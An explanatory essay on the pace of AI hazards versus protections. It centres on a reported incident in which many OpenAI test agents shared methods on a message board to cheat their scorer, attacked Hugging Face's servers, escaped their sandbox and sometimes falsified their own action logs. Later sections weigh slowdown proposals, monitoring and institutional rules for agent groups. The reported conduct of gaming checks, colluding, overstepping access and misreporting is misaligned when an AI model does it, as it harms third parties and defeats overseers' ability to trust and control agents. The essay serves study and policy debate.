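| 11 July | Hundreds of agents join the attack |
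| 12 July | Many agents stop at once, for unknown reasons |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts out the remaining agents |

The trouble began when agents were given tasks that had no solution. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its programs are impossible to break into with the specified flaw. Agents given such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and one posted a request for help that others could see.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the answer to any of their tasks, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. Most of their later work was aimed at fooling this check, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about it. OpenAI had not actually included such a check, so the agents could have scored full marks by just submitting the answers.

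More than a thousand agents acted on a false belief. They couldn't test it directly because they were scored only after they finished, so sharing information spread the mistake along with the useful results.

### How the attack spread

The message board grew quickly but not exponentially. After three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. In the next three hours, 23 more agents joined and the board gained only 765 messages. Many more agents joined on 10 and 11 July, when OpenAI launched more batches. Much of the growth in participants therefore came from OpenAI starting more agents, not from the board spreading faster among agents already running.

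Participation in the attack rose more sharply. About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part when one agent showed that it could read data from a Hugging Face server. Another agent reproduced the method and posted it. By that afternoon, over 90% were taking part. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined it.

The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group find a way to cheat, and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. About 95% of them were copies of one internal OpenAI model, so they may have agreed partly because identical agents reacted the same way to the same information, as in Anthropic's experiments. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. The Cooperative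 AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that there is no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the group.

New ways of organising the work spread too. On 9 July, one agent created a personal mailbox on the board, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent, apparently unaware of the first attempt, had the same idea. This time other agents copied it, and one of the copies received 124 entries. But not every method became common, and only about 7% of the agents in the records used a technique for falsifying parts of their own action logs.

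The incident connects the two kinds of hazard, because contact between agents spread the harmful behaviour and gave them new abilities. The Cooperative AI Foundation points out that agents used attack methods that others had shared. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved several things that even a long-running agent probably could not have achieved alone. For instance, some agents risked failing their own task to gather information about the scorer. That information reached the others after those agents' runs had ended, so a lone agent could never have used it.

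It is less certain how much collaboration helped overall. Wijk and colleagues say that some of it may have distracted the agents from their goal, which they did not reach during the period studied. Agents duplicated work, ignored each other's requests to wait and sometimes impersonated one another by mistake. There was also no comparison group of equally capable, isolated agents.

The records were so long that Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. Those agents made mistakes, and they used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also taken part in the attack. The number of messages is therefore more reliable than the account of the investigated agents' motives. The incident also happened under unusual conditions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the models were operating under reduced safeguards and that the main one was never meant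 for public release.

### Repairs that came too late

The incident is a rare case in which the protection lag can be measured for agents that communicate without permission. The contents list of OpenAI's technical report dates such communication to May, more than five weeks before the main message board appeared. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on others.

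The first repair gave little protection. When OpenAI replaced the software store on 6 July, it erased the old messages and also worked to close the flaw that had given agents administrator access. But agents could still leave messages without that access. The earliest runs investigators examined began at about 21:00 on 7 July, and agents were communicating again by 17:00 the next day. They later got out of their test environment through a separate, previously unknown flaw.

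The agents kept their access to Hugging Face's systems for about two days after they first stole data. This response was much faster than OpenAI's response to the earlier signs, but the agents needed only about 11 hours to go from reading data to running their own programs on Hugging Face's servers. A two-day lag can therefore be too long when hundreds of agents share each step as soon as one of them finds it.

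### Why biology may be different

Computer security suits AI agents especially well because they can test an attack within seconds, copy it exactly and send it to hundreds of other agents. Biology usually requires someone to do slow physical work, and written instructions don't give that person the practical skill to do it.

A randomised trial published in February 2026 found that AI models available in mid-2025 gave novices no statistically significant benefit in laboratory work. This is a reason not to assume that rapid progress in hacking implies equally rapid progress towards biological weapons. But the trial doesn't rule out a modest benefit, and it studied people using AI models, not groups of interacting agents. Models have also improved considerably since mid-2025, and people with more expertise than novices might misuse them too.

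## Proposals for keeping protection in step with discovery

The backlog of hazards without protections shrinks if hazards arrive more slowly or protections arrive sooner. Some proposals would slow AI development. Others would put protective technologies first, speed up safety research, or change the rules under which AI agents work together.

### Slower discovery

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signers included senior executives and wanted the tools in case a slowdown ever becomes necessary. Mowshowitz's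 *The Pacing of the Frontier* describes most of the signers as wanting fast progress but fearing an extreme acceleration.

In September, Dario Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argues that developers must slow down now, because AI increasingly helps to build its own successors and because of the attack on Hugging Face. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models then were too weak to show the failures that researchers need to study. But he believes an extra year or two now would greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it for alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as intended. As Gan noted, nobody has measured how much such a delay would help.

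At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to independent tests and give outside evaluators the same access as employees. They would also have to wait before using a new model to develop its successor, and meet safety thresholds before going further. The wait might last 60 to 90 days, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

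Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of this wait and may extend it. It has also delayed the first stage of training for its next models by at least six weeks, from November to January, and is moving more than 100 people to safety and security work, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

How much a wait slows progress depends on how quickly one model follows another. This table shows the most it could add, assuming that work on the next model stops completely in the meantime:

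| Time from one model to the next | Added by a 14-day wait | Added by a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 12% | 75% |
| 60 days | 23% | 150% |
| 30 days | 47% | 300% |

The real delay would be shorter than the 14-day wait because researchers can keep using the previous model. Even if each wait delayed progress by the full 14 days, Anthropic would need 26 of them to gain one of the years that Amodei wants. The rule matters more if models start to follow each other very quickly, because it sets a minimum time for each round of improvement. In Ord's model, such a minimum rules out a singularity. Companies would need to agree on what counts as a new model, since a developer could otherwise avoid the wait by updating an old one in many small steps.

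OpenAI has paused training twice. In August it stopped frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment, as Heath (2026) describes in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. In September it paused both training and evaluation of its most capable models, which it says put it at a real competitive disadvantage. At the end of November it was unclear whether that pause was over, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*. Both pauses followed security incidents, whereas Anthropic says no incident caused its own delay.

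It is hard to tell whether any of this has slowed the field. Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* points out that both companies kept releasing frontier models after September, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call but said research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding a model limits misuse by outsiders, but it would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during internal testing.

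The main obstacle is competition. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the AI companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing, whatever the others do, though all might prefer that everyone slowed down. The day before Amodei's November essay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for the latest leap in its Gemini models.

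*Coordinated Pausing* describes an earlier scheme in which developers would pause together if one of them found sufficiently dangerous capabilities in a model. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that a laboratory should pause in that situation. Agreeing on which capabilities are dangerous enough, or trusting a rival to stop, is much harder than agreeing in principle.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic partly support him, because they show that companies can act alone. But OpenAI says it often makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

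President Trump vowed in September never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. He could veto any law the new Congress passes, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. Amodei himself opposes a full pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

Others think his plan is too weak. Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed banning AI too powerful for people to control. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of the five elements but expects that a company acting in bad faith could easily game the risk reports. He also writes that the outside evaluators are not getting the full access the companies promised. Six METR researchers have had such access at Anthropic since mid-October, though apparently with limits that protect trade secrets.

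### A different order of discovery

Slowing everything down also delays protective inventions. In 2002 Bostrom proposed differential technological development, in which society would hold back dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. In *Differential Technology Development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues turned this into a principle for governments and funders, who would influence when interacting technologies arrive relative to each other.

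An early start can shorten the protection lag even if research gets no faster. If protection takes three years to build and work begins two years before the hazard appears, the lag is one year instead of three.

Sandbrink and colleagues cite many governments' support for low-emission energy as a precedent. It shows that policy can favour a safer technology over a dangerous one. But governments began this support long after people started burning fossil fuels, when the harm was already known. For a new hazard, someone has to recognise the danger before the technology exists.

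Mistakes would be common even if reviewers had good judgement. Suppose that 2% of 1,000 research projects would lead to a hazard, and that reviewers flag and delay 90% of those and 10% of the harmless ones. They would delay 18 hazardous projects and 98 harmless ones, so about 84% of the delayed projects would be harmless. Two hazardous projects would go ahead. Reviewing projects one at a time would also miss hazards that arise only when someone combines two harmless technologies.

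In some fields, the same discovery can both protect and endanger people. When an AI agent finds a flaw in a program, this helps whoever learns of it first, whether the program's maintainers or attackers. The agent's developer can influence who learns first by controlling who can use the agent. Anthropic, for example, has paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better misuse classifiers, which are programs that detect harmful requests.

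OpenAI proposes a similar rule for capabilities. In an essay published on 30 November, it argued that developers should have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports. This rule wouldn't require anyone to sort technologies into safe and dangerous ones in advance, but someone would have to measure capability.

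OpenAI favours perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable without crossing a threshold. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's published figures, which come from its internal code. The essay proposes no way to enforce the limits.

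### Faster protection

If AI speeds up the search for hazards, it might also speed up the search for protections. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its automated alignment researchers, AI agents that carry out safety research, mitigated all ten failures they targeted. It warned against comparing the agents directly with the 28 human researchers in its report. The result is evidence that agents can do useful protective work, but not that they do it better or faster than people.

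The experiments in which agents shared discoveries suggest that such work will advance fastest where a verifier can check each result. Some protective work can be checked this way. For example, after fixing a flaw in a program, an engineer can repeat the original attack to see whether it still succeeds. According to Constantin, Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, although that number doesn't show how serious they were or how many remain.

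Much protective work is harder to check because its goal is that something never happens. An attacker needs only one method that works and can often tell at once whether it has, while a defender has to show that no method works. If a safeguard blocks all of 3,000 test attacks, the true success rate of such attacks could still be as high as about 0.1%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, there is a 63% chance that at least one of a thousand independent attempts would succeed. These figures assume that real attackers use the same methods as the testers.

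AI models make checking harder still, because they can change their behaviour to pass a test. The agents that attacked Hugging Face spent most of their effort trying to fool a scorer. OpenAI reports that models get harder to monitor as they become more capable. A program that checks mathematical proofs doesn't have this weakness, since a proof is equally valid whoever wrote it. Verifiers for discovery could therefore stay reliable while verifiers for alignment get worse, in which case automation would help discovery more than protection.

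Laws also take time, however fast research moves. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes all day to greet another tree.

### Different rules of interaction

Most alignment research tries to correct one model at a time. Evans and colleagues argue that this will not be enough once billions of people and agents interact. They propose "institutional alignment", in which developers give agents roles, rules and ways to check each other, modelled on organisations and markets. A court, for example, gives judges, lawyers and juries separate duties, so a fair verdict doesn't depend on any one person being impartial. They argue for this proposal by analogy, as they do for their forecast of an intelligence explosion.

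Han (2026), in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, tested which failures a change of rules can repair. In one experiment, a group had to find the right answer out of 12 using 16 cards, each with one clue. Groups that had more of the clues did better, although their agents were no more intelligent. When three agents with two cards each copied their clues into a shared table, a final agent used it to choose the right answer 26% of the time. The success rate was 96% with four cards each, and 100% when four agents covered all 16 cards exactly once.

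Han also compared small models that followed such rules with a model almost nine times their size that made the same number of attempts without them. The table includes two of these comparisons:

| Failure | Rule | Effect on correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No agent has enough clues | Divide up the clues and pool them | 58 percentage points more than the larger model |
| Agents submit invalid reports | Check reports before they enter the shared record | 100% instead of 0% |
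| Several agents repeat one mistake | Check each claim against its source | 68 percentage points more than the larger model |
| Agents misreport for their own gain | Inspect 10% of reports | 53.5% instead of 26.5% |

The last result comes from a simulation in which inspectors could recognise a false report. When they couldn't, even the harshest penalties had no effect. Han also tried to provoke dishonesty in real language models, but they reported truthfully in all 2,400 decisions, so the experiment can't show whether inspections would restrain AI agents that would otherwise deceive.

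Better models may not need all of these rules. In a smaller test, rules helped DeepSeek V3.2 considerably but made no difference to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could work out the same things without them. The tasks were also artificial, and Han designed each one to contain a particular failure. The large gains therefore show that a rule can fix that failure, but not how common the failure is in practice.

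These rules make a group better at reaching its goal, even if the goal is harmful. Requiring evidence for every claim might have corrected the false belief that spread among OpenAI's agents, but the agents could then have cheated more efficiently. Rules protect people outside the group only if they also govern what the group may do and an outsider can check that its members comply.

Limits on contact might meet this condition more easily, because a developer can control which agents may exchange messages. They would also slow the spread of a harmful method, and might reduce innovation only slightly. Partly connected groups did better than fully connected ones in Derex and Boyd's remedy game, and the workers in *Stateless Language Agents* made more progress when only the Advisor could read everyone's results. That arrangement also gives an inspector a single place to look, although a mistake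 by the Advisor would affect every worker.

But other results suggest that limits on interaction could also prevent useful discoveries. Agents on EinsteinArena broke the kissing-number record by copying and improving strangers' solutions, which strict isolation would have prevented. The experiments that favoured limits were also small, with six players or at most 15 workers, while Anthropic runs about 30,000 agents at once. Limits also work only if they hold, and OpenAI's attempt to isolate its agents failed.

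Nobody has tested at scale how much such limits would reduce innovation or improve safety. To test this, a developer could randomly assign large teams to full or partial contact and plant a harmless but forbidden shortcut in each. The developer could then measure both effects by counting the verified results and the agents that adopted the shortcut.
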